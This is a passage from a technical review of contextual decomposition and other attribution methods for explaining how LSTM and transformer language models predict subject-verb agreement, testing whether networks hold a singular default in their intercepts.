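The inside parts of two separate words need not add up to the inside part of both words together, and Saphra and Lopez turned that difference into a measurement. They decompose the hidden state three times, with word A in focus, with word B in focus, and with both. Under the original interaction rule, a product of a signal from A and a gate share from B is outside in both single-word runs, but inside when both words are in focus. Their "decompositional interdependence" is the size of the difference relative to the joint part:

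$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert \beta^h_{A \cup B} - (\beta^h_A + \beta^h_B) \rVert}{\lVert \beta^h_{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If a hidden state had one element, with inside parts of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 for both, the interdependence would be (0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375. A value of zero means that the two words contribute independently. Idioms should score high, because a phrase like "piece of cake" can mean an easy task, which none of its words means separately.

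Saphra and Lopez applied the measure to pairs of words in parsed English sentences. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one grammatical link away from "questions" and four away from "the". Words further apart in the sentence were less interdependent. Among pairs the same distance apart, interdependence generally fell as the number of grammatical links between the words rose.

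Murdoch and colleagues had already used the same difference to study negation, without reducing it to a length. They subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. The results clearly separated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from phrases such as "isn't very interesting".

Both findings suggest that the division of credit is not arbitrary, since an arbitrary division would be unlikely to track grammar or negation. But neither shows that the amounts are right, because a method that gave every word half the correct credit would produce the same interdependence values.

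### Comparison with a simpler model

Murdoch and colleagues tested word scores by comparing them with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which gives each word one fixed coefficient and adds them up. They argue that when such a model predicts well, researchers generally treat its coefficients as the gold standard for interpretation. Theirs did predict well, with 83.2% accuracy on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), compared with 87.2% for the LSTM. On Yelp reviews, its error rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.6% for the LSTM.

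The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76 on SST and 0.52 on Yelp. The SST result was the best of the five methods tested, slightly ahead of a gradient-based method at 0.72. On Yelp, an earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam did better, at 0.56.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, reject this measure because logistic regression on single words ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. The coefficient of "favorite" is the same in "my favorite" and "used to be my favorite". If an LSTM gave the word less weight in the second phrase, a method that correctly showed this would correlate less with the coefficients than one that missed it.

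The same objection applies to the tests on longer phrases. Murdoch and colleagues searched SST for reviews in which a phrase making up one to two thirds of the text has the opposite sentiment to the whole. They measured how well each method's scores separate positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, and the next best method 0.61. But the labels describe each phrase without the rest of the review, and the LSTM may treat the phrase differently in context. The test shows that the method can recover the sentiment of a phrase on its own, which was the purpose of its strict interaction rule, but explaining agreement requires knowing what the network does with "boys" in a particular sentence.

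### Networks with a known answer

Arras and colleagues looked for a task in which the correct credit is known in advance. They trained LSTMs to read a sequence of numbers, pick out two of them, and either add them or subtract the second from the first. Each input step has two slots. The two relevant numbers appear in one slot and the rest in the other, so the network can tell them apart without an extra marker.

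The networks have a single hidden unit and 17 trainable parameters. Arras and colleagues trained 50 of them for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The average squared error was below 0.0001. Because these networks do almost exactly what the task requires, each of the two numbers should receive credit in proportion to its value, with a minus sign for the second number in subtraction. All other inputs should receive no credit.

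On addition, contextual decomposition was nearly perfect. Its scores correlated with both numbers at more than 0.999, and 99.9% of the credit went to the right two positions. On subtraction it failed:

| Method, on subtraction | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Contextual decomposition (2018) | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
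| Setting one input to zero | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |

On average, the score for the first number tended to fall as the number grew, although it should have risen, and half of the credit went to numbers that the network does not use. The results varied greatly between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for the correlation between the first number and its score. The mean squared error between the credit for the two numbers and the network's output was 0.05. Giving both numbers zero credit would have produced an error of about 0.04, because both numbers lie between 0.5 and 1 and their difference is usually small.

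Arras and colleagues suggest that saturated gates may be the cause, because the decomposition divides their output inaccurately. In the saturated gate described earlier, it assigned almost half of the output to a phrase, although removing the phrase changed nothing.

The interaction rule may also contribute. A network can add numbers without regard to their order, but to subtract, it has to use its gates to track which number came first. The original rule moves a signal to the outside part whenever the share of the gate multiplying it came from another input. GCD uses a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps such signals in the inside part. It might therefore do better on subtraction, but Arras and colleagues tested only the original 2018 version.

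Subtraction is the more relevant task for the number results, where order also matters. In "The boys near the car", the network has to use the earlier noun and disregard the later one. Arras and colleagues consider passing their test a minimum requirement for trusting a method on harder tasks. A language model with two layers of 650 units may spread information over many gates that are less saturated, so the method may not fail there. But this is the only test here with a known answer, and it gives reason to doubt the size of individual scores.

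### Finding the influential words

The method does better on tests that only require ranking words. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each of 1,849 film review sentences and measured how this changed a sentiment LSTM's accuracy. They scaled the results so that removing random words scores 0 and removing the words that matter most according to a brute-force search scores 100. The search deletes each word in turn and records the change in the predicted probability.

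In sentences that the LSTM classified correctly, the words with the highest relevance to the correct class were removed first. Contextual decomposition scored 92 on this test and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 97. In misclassified sentences, the words that counted most against the correct class were removed to see whether accuracy improved. Contextual decomposition scored 36 on this second test and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 49.

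*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) distinguishes selectivity, finding the words that matter most, from fidelity, giving them scores of the right size. The sentiment test measures selectivity, and the arithmetic test measures fidelity. The evidence for default reasoning depends on both. Identifying "boys" as the main source of "greet" in a decomposition matrix requires a correct ranking, whereas a pruned prediction requires accurate score sizes because it compares two scores that may differ only slightly.

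### The same phrase in different contexts

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, show that the inside part depends on words outside the phrase, even under the strict rule of 2018. The argument needs only the formula for an activation function. With the intercept $b$ first in the order, the inside part after a sigmoid is

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta + \gamma + b) - \sigma(\gamma + b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta + b) - \sigma(b)\big]$$

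The first bracket contains γ, which comes from the other words. If those words change, β′ changes too, even when β stays the same.

Jin and colleagues consider this a defect because they want to measure the gain from combining two phrases. That gain is the score of the combination minus the scores of the two phrases, so each phrase's score must not already include the effect of the other. Saphra and Lopez's interdependence measure has the same weakness.

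Their remedy is to average over many contexts. A separate language model generates replacements for up to ten words around the phrase, and the LSTM processes 20 such versions. For each activation function, the program records the total input $h$ in every version and calculates

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{h \in S} \big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of recorded inputs. In an example with invented numbers, a tanh has no intercept and receives 2 from the phrase, while three sampled contexts supply −1, 1 and 5.

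| Context's input | Phrase's share, one context | Phrase's share, averaged over contexts |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.244 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.586 |
| 5 | 0.482 | 0.586 |

On LSTMs, the sampled version agreed better with the comparison scores. On SST, the correlation with the coefficients of a linear model rose from 0.62 to 0.72, and with human ratings of whole phrases from 0.47 to 0.57. On Yelp, the increase was from 0.75 to 0.78. Jin and colleagues also tested the method on BERT, a transformer.

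It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from sampling, because the new formula also always adds the phrase last and counts every product that involves the phrase towards the inside part. The comparison scores ignore context, so a method that averages context away has an advantage. Giving the LSTM only the phrase scored 0.68 on SST words and 0.79 on Yelp, both higher than the original decomposition.

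For verb agreement, a word's contribution is meant to depend partly on context, since GCD counts the gate shares of other words. Averaging over contexts would measure what "boys" contributes in general rather than in this sentence. But this dependence makes conditions harder to compare. The subject is singular in both SS and SP sentences, yet under ¬INTERCEPT its inside part favours the correct verb in 72.7% of SS sentences and 60.5% of SP sentences. The second noun's signal is outside in both cases, so the difference probably comes from that noun's effect on the gates.

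### Changing the order rule

In their appendix, Jumelet and colleagues repeat every calculation with the intercept first in the order, which shows directly how much this technical choice can matter. The table compares the percentages of correct verb forms under the two orderings. All figures include the decoder intercepts.

| Condition | IN, all orders | IN, intercept first | ¬INTERCEPT, all orders | ¬INTERCEPT, intercept first |
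|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple S | 73.3 | 100 | 69.7 | 7.7 |
| NounPP SS | 93.0 | 91.2 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| NounPP SP | 90.3 | 91.7 | 60.5 | 14.3 |
| NamePP SS | 97.7 | 91.2 | 76.2 | 12.4 |
| Simple P | 100 | 100 | 100 | 65.7 |
| NounPP PS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.7 |
| NounPP PP | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 81.0 |
| NamePP PS | 98.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 82.0 |

Under both rules, removing the intercept products hurts singular predictions more than plural ones, and Jumelet and colleagues conclude that singular predictions depend more on the intercepts. But the size of the effect varies greatly with the rule. For the same network and the same Simple singular sentences, ¬INTERCEPT is right 69.7% of the time under one rule and 7.7% under the other.

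One of the arguments for the default also depends on the rule. With all orders, IN scores 73.3% on Simple singular sentences, which suggests that the model needs something outside the subject. With the intercept first, IN scores 100%, so the result no longer suggests this. In the other singular conditions, IN gives similar results under both rules.

Another problem with the intercept-first results is that ¬INTERCEPT picks the plural verb more often after singular subjects than after plural ones. It does so after 92% of singular subjects and 66% of plural ones on Simple sentences, and after 85% and 82% on NounPP. The singular and plural versions of a sentence use the same verb, so the decoder intercepts cannot cause this difference. The remaining part of the subject's contribution must tend to favour the plural less after a plural subject than after a singular one, although the full model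 gets all the Simple sentences right.

A negative gate share could produce such a reversal. Suppose a forget gate receives 1 from its intercept and −0.5 from the words, giving it a value of 0.622. If the intercept goes first and is also credited with the sigmoid's value of 0.5 at zero, its share is 0.731, which leaves −0.109 for the words. ¬INTERCEPT would multiply the stored memory by that negative number, so a trace of the plural would count as evidence for the singular. The same can happen when all orders are used. The very low singular accuracies in the appendix are therefore weak evidence that the network has no information about singular subjects. They may show only that the remaining parts no longer represent the subject properly.

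The results for IN with plural subjects and for INTERCEPT* are more robust to the choice of rule. The subject alone gives the correct plural verb at least 98% of the time under either rule. INTERCEPT* favours the singular even more strongly with the intercept first, and its accuracy on Simple plural sentences falls from 32.7% to 7.3%.

### Pruning is not an intervention

Causal claims usually rest on an intervention, in which a researcher changes something, reruns the model and observes the output. Pruning only ignores part of the output of an ordinary run, so it cannot establish the causal relation between plural subjects and verbs that Jumelet and colleagues infer from it.

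Decomposition and intervention can give different results even for a single element of the cell state. Suppose this element holds 0.8 from "boys" when the network reaches "near". The forget gate receives 2 from "near", 1 from the intercept and nothing from "boys", so its value is 0.953.

| Procedure | Memory of "boys" after "near" |
|---|---|
| Decomposition under IN | 0.76 |
| Decomposition under the original rule, all orders | 0.52 |
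| Running the gate again with no input from "near" | 0.58 |

IN overstates what would remain without "near", because it counts the full effect of the open gate. The original rule understates it, because averaging over orders assigns some of the intercept's effect to "near". In a full sentence, the gap between the decomposition and the result of actually removing "near" can grow, since the removal would also change the hidden state and therefore the gates at "the" and "car".

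A pruned prediction can contradict what the network actually predicts, even when it gives useful information about the network. In another experiment, Saphra and Lopez trained LSTMs on random symbols with one rule, that a certain opening symbol predicts a closing symbol several steps later, as "either" predicts "or". When the sequences between the two symbols also occurred often elsewhere in the training data, the network failed to predict the closing symbol after a new sequence. With only the opening symbol in focus, the inside part did predict it. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the network had learned the rule, but its prediction also relied on interactions with the familiar sequences.

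Interventions can also be unreliable. Setting an input to zero gave poor results on subtraction, probably, according to Arras and colleagues, because the networks had been trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a set of interventions within a stated margin, and the model must have been trained to handle the altered states that those interventions create.

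By this standard, the influence of a subject is easier to test than the influence of the constants. Replacing "boys" with "boy" gives another ordinary English sentence, so the change in the preference for "greet" over "greets" is a fair measure of the effect of the noun's number. Deleting the noun would leave "The near the car", which is unlike anything in the training text. Setting the gates' intercepts to zero is an even worse test, because the network has never run without them and every gate would change at every word. If singular predictions then failed, the cause might be general damage to the network rather than the loss of a default.

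### A checklist for using the method

A researcher repeating the 2019 analysis or applying it to another model can guard against most of these problems with five checks.

1. Compare β + γ with the ordinary state at every position and layer, as well as at the logits. Calculate the two parts separately, because a part defined as the remainder always passes. A relative error much above 0.00001 suggests a mistake in the program.
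2. Run the analysis with all orders and with the intercept first. Report both sets of figures, and rely only on differences that have the same direction in both.
3. Use several interaction sets, including one that drops intercepts as signals but keeps them as gates. This separates content that comes from the constants from memory that the constants merely preserve.
4. Give the scores with and without the decoder intercepts, for every order rule. Report the average difference between the two candidate words as well as the percentage of correct predictions.
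5. Compare the scores with an intervention that keeps the input ordinary, such as exchanging a singular noun for its plural. If a large inside contribution goes with a small change in the model's preference, describe it as a share of the credit and not as a cause.

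## Checking the default by other methods

The case for a singular default so far rests on one method, and its figures depend on how it assigns contributions. Other researchers have disabled parts of networks, scored the inputs differently, compared networks with people, and altered what transformers store about the subject. Their results bear on three claims: that a network prefers the singular when evidence is weak, that this preference comes from the intercepts, and that plural predictions need evidence to override it.

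### Disabling one unit at a time

Lakretz and colleagues used the same English LSTM as Jumelet and colleagues. They fixed the activation of each of the network's 1,300 units at zero, one unit at a time, and repeated the agreement tests for each. This procedure, called ablation, is an intervention, unlike pruning.

Two units had an exceptional effect. Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and unit 988 only when it was singular. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

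| Example or source | Condition | Intact | Without 776 (plural) | Without 988 (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | SS | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | SP | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | PS | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | PP | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | PS | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | S | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
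| The boys openly and deliberately greet | P | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| Wikipedia sentences | Mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing unit 988 brings accuracy on SP sentences close to chance, so the network stores the singular and relies on it when a plural noun comes between subject and verb. Like the GCD results, this counts against the strongest form of the default, in which the network stores only plurals.

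The results are consistent with a weaker default. When both nouns are plural, removing the plural unit lowers accuracy by 20.7 percentage points, but when both are singular, removing the singular unit lowers it by less than 10. The model can apparently still choose the right verb for a singular subject without the singular unit, as long as no plural noun interferes. This weakly supports the claim that plurals need evidence. However, with an adverb before the verb, as in "The boys near the cars kindly greet", the plural loss also falls below 10 points. With two adverbs and no second noun, the singular and plural losses are similar, at 16.7 and 20.1 points.

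The four NounPP conditions also give a rough measure of the preference for the singular. When the unit for each sentence's subject number is ablated, the network picks the singular in 54% to 57% of cases, compared with 49% when it is intact. This is a shift in the expected direction, but the result is still far below the 98% obtained with GCD for the constants alone. One reason may be that the decoder intercepts, which favour plural verbs, still affect the ablated network's output.

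The effect appears to be larger on the Wikipedia sentences. Removing the plural unit lowers accuracy on them by 18.6 points, while removing the singular unit has no comparable effect. If 32% of the subjects are plural, as in the sample of Linzen and colleagues, and the whole loss falls on them, accuracy on plural subjects would drop by about 58 points, to 42% at most. The network would then mostly choose the singular for these subjects. Lakretz and colleagues do not split this result by number, which would be the simplest way to check.

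They also found ten short-range units, which store the grammatical number of the latest noun and update when a new noun appears. The two long-range units almost always stored the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. This agrees with the GCD results for plural subjects.

### Twenty Italian networks

The English plural verb form is also the infinitive, which complicates this question, whereas Italian has separate forms. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) studied an Italian LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had published, and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units in each network by how much damage removing each one alone caused. Then they removed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

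Average accuracy on PS sentences fell to chance after two units were removed and eventually dropped to about 10%. At that point, the damaged networks chose a singular verb after a plural subject about nine times out of ten. Accuracy on SP sentences stayed higher in all 20 networks. The researchers call this a "default bias" towards the singular and link it to the 2019 finding.

Unit 815 in the published network shows the asymmetry especially clearly. Its cell state is positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one, so it encodes both singular and plural. Removing it lowers accuracy from 94% to 75% on PS sentences, but only from 98% to 95% on SP sentences. If singular and plural verbs depended equally on stored evidence, the two losses should be similar. Removing one unit at a time cannot reveal whether other units hold a backup copy of the singular. Unless they do, this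 is good evidence that the network needs stored information to predict plural verbs but not singular ones.

Removing the long-range units pushed accuracy below chance on PS sentences but did not lower it as much on SP sentences. This difference is evidence against the rival explanation that the network, without those units, simply follows the nearest noun, which is singular in a PS sentence. Following the nearest noun should harm accuracy on both sentence types equally. A cleaner test would remove the same units and use PP sentences, where neither noun could account for a singular verb.

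Word frequency is harder to exclude as an explanation. If most subjects in Italian Wikipedia are singular, as in the English sample, singular verbs will also be more common, and a network that defaulted to the more common form would choose them. The Italian results thus show that the preference for the singular appears in another language and across many training runs, but not that it is independent of frequency. They also don't show where in the network the preference arises, since after the ablation it could come from the gates' intercepts, the decoder intercepts or the remaining units.

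### Scores from other attribution methods

Hao applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the English LSTM. The method takes the difference between the logits of the correct and the wrong verb as the starting relevance and passes it backwards through the network. At each sum, it divides the relevance among the terms in proportion to their values, so terms of 3 and 1 that share a relevance of 2 receive 1.5 and 0.5. Gates receive no relevance. Starting from the difference avoids the misleading shares of the 2019 matrices.

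The subject received the largest score in 65% of simple sentences, but in only 32% of sentences with a prepositional phrase. The network tended to be more accurate on sentence types where this percentage was higher (correlation 0.65). This supports the claim that the network uses evidence from the subject when singular and plural are taken together.

Some scores differ by number. In sentences such as "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is", a singular subject has a slightly negative average score, so it counts against "is". The word "The", which has no number, reverses the sign. This resembles the 2019 result that much of the support for singular verbs comes from words without number. But the earlier verb "knows" is also singular and gives the network another cue, so the sentence does not isolate the effect of a default.

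Hao's error analysis suggests the opposite. When the verb to be predicted was "like" or "likes" inside a relative clause, the network sometimes wrongly chose "like" but never wrongly chose "likes". In clauses without "that", this mistake accounted for 63% of all errors, and accuracy rose from 85% to 93% when Hao left the verb out. "Like" can also be a preposition, a noun or an adjective, so the network may predict it for reasons other than agreement. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes a related effect in models that fill in missing words. These models favour the more frequent form of verbs they have rarely seen. A preference that changes from verb to verb is not a default for a grammatical category, and it can hide such a default.

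Layer-wise relevance propagation also assigns relevance to the intercepts, but Hao's published scores cover only the words. Adding up the intercepts' scores separately for singular and plural verbs would give a second estimate of how much the intercepts contribute to predicting each form, without Shapley values or interaction sets.

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) traced influence along individual routes through the network's components. It attributed most of the influence to one route and two cell-state neurons, even with attractors present. This is consistent with the small number of units Lakretz and colleagues found. The result concerns how the network carries evidence of number, not what it does when there is none.

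### Plural attractors in people and networks

People also make agreement errors, and they are more likely to use a wrong plural verb after "The key to the cabinets" than a wrong singular one after "The keys to the cabinet". Bock and Miller's 1991 experiments are the usual source for this in English. In their Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues cite them along with later work on Italian, Spanish, French and Russian. Linguists call the effect markedness, because the plural is a marked feature that can wrongly influence the verb, while the singular has no such feature.

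The English LSTM published by Gulordava and colleagues makes more errors with plural attractors (12.8%) than with singular ones (8.0%), as people do. Their Italian LSTM shows the reverse, with error rates of about 2% for plural attractors and 6% for singular ones. All 20 Italian networks did better on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor (SP) than on those with a plural subject and a singular attractor (PS). Italian speakers make more errors with plural attractors, so the networks do not match them.

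The mismatch arises because "default" means different things in the two cases. In people, the effect depends on the attractor, since a singular noun interferes less than a plural one. A singular default in a network's constants would take over whenever information about the subject fades, so it should mainly harm plural subjects, as in Italian. The English network's errors look more like people's, but they may come from the frequency of infinitives. The human findings show that an asymmetry between singular and plural is not unique to LSTMs, but they do not confirm the 2019 account of where the network's asymmetry comes from.

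Lakretz and colleagues also tested 61 Italian students, who read sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a violation. The main comparisons use only sentences with a plural attractor, because these produce more errors, so they cannot measure the difference between plural and singular attractors. They concern nested sentences such as "The son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids", in which both subjects come before either verb. When the subjects differed in number, both people and the network made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. People did slightly better than chance on the inner verb. The network did worse than chance because it usually gave that verb the number of the main subject, so the error came from another noun rather than from a default.

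### Changing number in transformers

Several later studies altered number information inside transformers. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) did this in BERT. BERT's verb form was correct 91% of the time before the intervention and wrong up to 85% of the time afterwards. Stored number information therefore controls the verb form, which a probe alone could not have shown. But the error rate combines changes in both directions, so it does not show whether plurals are easier to turn into singulars than the reverse.

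*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes an intervention on six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. It identifies one direction in the hidden state that controls verb number, then reflects the state along that direction to the opposite side. A reflection treats singular and plural alike, so it is not designed to reveal a default. Setting the component along that direction to zero would be more informative, because the model would then predict a verb without it. But zero may not be neutral, so a researcher would also need to measure where words without number fall along the direction.

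The most detailed evidence comes from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They followed ten training runs of Pythia-410m and one of Pythia-1b, two small open transformers, through 143,000 training steps. At steps 256 and 512, the models always ranked the singular verb first, whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the median Pythia-410m run got both sentences right in 96.9% of singular-plural pairs.

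So the models certainly had an early preference for the singular and had to learn to override it. But it may have been a preference for frequent words, like the one Michaelov and Arnett found early in training. Yao and colleagues tested "is", "was" and "has" against "are", "were" and "have", and "is" is more common than "are". Separate figures for "has" and "have" would help. Because "have" is also the infinitive, an early preference for "has" would be harder to explain by overall frequency.

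In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues isolated a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that copies information between word positions. Ten of the neurons, which they call "plural detectors", act at the subject. These neurons respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns only about as strongly as to words that aren't nouns. This is close to the imaginary network that records something only after a plural subject and otherwise produces the singular. Of the results from other methods, this one best fits the claim that plurals need evidence.

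Two interventions show that the circuit matters. Both use the average log ratio between the probabilities of the correct and the wrong verb.

| Pythia-1b | Average log ratio | Correct verb compared with wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.48 | About 32 times as probable |
| Circuit set to its average activity | 0.76 | About twice as probable |
| Circuit given values from the opposite number | −2.29 | About one tenth as probable |

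These averages combine singular and plural subjects, so they cannot reveal a default that remains after training. If the ratio were 5.48 for singular subjects and 1.48 for plural ones, the average would still be 3.48. Detectors set to their average activity would still signal some plurality, because half of the sentences behind that average have plural subjects. To test for a default, a researcher could give the detectors the values they have at words that are not nouns, then check whether the model chooses singular verbs after both kinds of subject.

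The circuit is also only part of the mechanism. Yao and colleagues selected it partly by hand and report that another head and neurons at the preposition carry number information too, so the model might encode the singular separately outside the circuit.

### Masculine forms

The Italian networks can also be tested on gender, because Italian adjectives agree with their nouns. In "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), "basso" is masculine to agree with "ragazzo". Lakretz and colleagues removed units in the same way as for number. After they removed three units, accuracy was 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for feminine subjects with a masculine one. The networks were close to guessing, and chose the masculine form in about 52% of cases. Accuracy did not fall below chance in either condition, and the researchers conclude that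 they saw no default for gender.

This limits the claim of a masculine default but does not contradict the English result. An Italian adjective takes its gender from a noun that always has one, whereas "he" and "she" refer to people whose gender may be unknown. The English preference could come from how often texts mention men, from stereotypes about occupations, or from a default that applies when nothing indicates gender. The 25 LSTMs studied by Davis and van Schijndel also preferred masculine pronouns, so the preference is not an artefact of GCD, but its source remains unclear.

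The three transformer studies above altered number, not gender. To separate a default from a stereotype, a researcher could start by giving a current model the prompt "The person greeted the visitor because", where neither noun names an occupation or a gender. The researcher could then compare the model's odds of "he" over "she" with the odds in its training text after similar clauses. Equal odds would suggest that the model had learned the frequencies. If the model's odds were higher, frequency in that position could not fully explain them.

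### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changes the intercepts, so none directly tests the claim that the preference is located in them. Ablating a unit removes its entire output, including what its intercepts contribute. The wiring of the English LSTM gives only a hint. Lakretz and colleagues found a "syntax unit" that stays active from the subject to the verb and has unusually strong connections to both number units. These connections help preserve the subject's number by pushing the number units' forget gates open and their input gates shut. But Lakretz and colleagues compared the syntax unit's influence with that of other units, not with that of the intercepts.

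A direct test would edit the intercepts of the English LSTM and measure how the difference between the two logits changes:

$$\Delta = z_{greets} - z_{greet}$$

A researcher can easily set the decoder intercepts of "greets" and "greet" to the same value, which shifts Δ by a known constant and leaves every internal state unchanged. Setting the intercepts inside the LSTM to zero would disrupt the network too much, but a researcher could reduce them in small steps and check at each step that the network still predicts ordinary text well. Random changes of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from general damage to the network.

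The candidate's intercepts and the gates' intercepts should change separately, to distinguish singular content from preserved memory of the subject. Suppose Δ is 2 after a singular subject and −2 after a plural one:

| Effect of the edit | Δ after a singular subject | Δ after a plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Removes 0.5 of a constant push towards the singular | 1.5 | −2.5 |
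| Removes a quarter of the stored number information | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The result for singular subjects is the same in both cases, so only the results for plural subjects can distinguish them. If the intercepts contain a singular default, weakening them should strengthen plural predictions as well as weaken singular ones.

A second version would train new networks without the candidate intercepts, using several random starting points as in the Italian study. These networks would never have relied on the intercepts, so leaving them out could not damage the networks. If the networks still favoured the singular when the subject's number was unclear, the default would not depend on those intercepts. If the preference disappeared, the 2019 explanation would have much stronger support.

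## Repeating the test in a recurrent model with attention

Most language models since 2019 use attention, which the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues lacks. In 2021, Kersten and colleagues trained four new networks, two with attention and two without, and used contextual decomposition to measure how strongly the subject supports each verb form. The networks' predictions don't fit the attributions, which at first sight suggest a singular default. This mismatch raises doubts about the decomposition.

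### Adding attention to an LSTM

An LSTM has to carry information about "boys" through its gates at every later word. Attention gives a network a direct route back to earlier positions. The network keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier position $j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and calculates a query $q$ at the current position. It compares the query with every key, uses softmax to turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values in proportion to those weights:

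$$w_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\Big(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\Big) \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. At "car", a large weight on the position of "boys" could bring the plural forward without the memory cell. But *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) points out that attention weights do not directly determine how much a word contributes to the output. A decomposition therefore also has to trace the values.

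The attention model in the experiment is the SHA-RNN (single headed attention recurrent neural network). *Single Headed Attention RNN* (Merity, 2019) introduced it as a small alternative to transformers. Each block has an LSTM and a feed-forward layer, and one block also has an attention head. Merity tested a four-layer version on Wikipedia text and measured the average number of bits needed to encode each character. The average was 1.330 bits without attention, 1.076 with one head and 1.068 with a head in every layer, so a single head provided nearly all of the improvement.

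Kersten and colleagues chose the SHA-RNN over a transformer so that both of their architectures would have an LSTM at their core. They hoped this would isolate the effect of attention, whereas a transformer differs from an LSTM in several ways at once. But the comparison does not fully isolate attention, because the SHA-RNN also adds a feed-forward layer and layer normalisation, which rescales the network's states. A closer control would be the SHA-RNN without its attention head, which Merity had already shown to be trainable.

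### Four networks and five templates

Kersten and colleagues trained one LSTM and one SHA-RNN on English Wikipedia text, and another pair on Dutch. The LSTMs have two layers of 650 units, like the network studied in 2019, but use the same weights for the embeddings and the decoder. The SHA-RNNs have two blocks, each with an LSTM of 650 units. Only the first block has attention, because the design places the attention head in the second-to-last block.

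The SHA-RNN predicts ordinary text slightly better than the LSTM in both languages. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next words. The SHA-RNN's perplexity is 53.25 in English and 32.54 in Dutch, compared with 56.24 and 34.24 for the LSTM.

The agreement test uses five sentence templates, filled with frequent words from the training text:

| Template | English example | Subject of the tested verb |
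|---|---|---|
| Simple | The boy greets | boy |
| NounPP | The boys at the car greet | boys |
| NamePP | The boys at Pat greet | boys |
| SConj | The boy greets and the mothers miss | mothers |
| ThatNounPP | The boy thinks that the mothers at the car miss | mothers |

Varying the number of each noun gives 20 conditions per language. The difficulty with English verb frequencies remains in Dutch, because the Dutch plural present form is also the infinitive. For example, "groeten" means both "greet" after a plural subject and "to greet".

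Kersten and colleagues then add a subject attribution test. For each sentence, they use GCD to calculate how much the subject contributes to the matching verb form and to the other form. The sentence counts as correct if the contribution to the matching form is higher. After "The boys at the car", for example, "boys" should contribute more to "greet" than to "greets". If the scores are raw contributions to the logits, this is the same comparison as the 2019 pruned prediction for the subject, with the decoder intercepts left out.

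### Rules for layer normalisation and softmax

The 2019 equations cover only the operations in an LSTM, so Kersten and colleagues had to add rules for layer normalisation and for the softmax inside the attention head. Layer normalisation takes a list of numbers $a$, subtracts their mean $m$ and divides by their standard deviation $s$. It then applies a learned scaling $\alpha$ and adds a learned constant $\delta$:

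$$\mathrm{LN}(a) = \alpha \odot \frac{a - m}{s} + \delta$$

To divide the result, they normalise the inside part as if it were the complete state and give the rest to the outside part:

$$\beta' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta) - \delta \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta + \gamma) - \mathrm{LN}(\beta) + \delta$$

The softmax rule has the same structure:

$$\beta' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta) \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta + \gamma) - \mathrm{softmax}(\beta)$$

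In both cases the two parts add up to the true output. The rules keep information from γ out of β, as Kersten and colleagues wanted, because β′ depends only on β. They also avoid the problem Jin and colleagues found in the original method, where the other words can change the phrase's share at an activation function. But for a given β, β′ is the same whether the phrase supplies most of the state or almost none of it.

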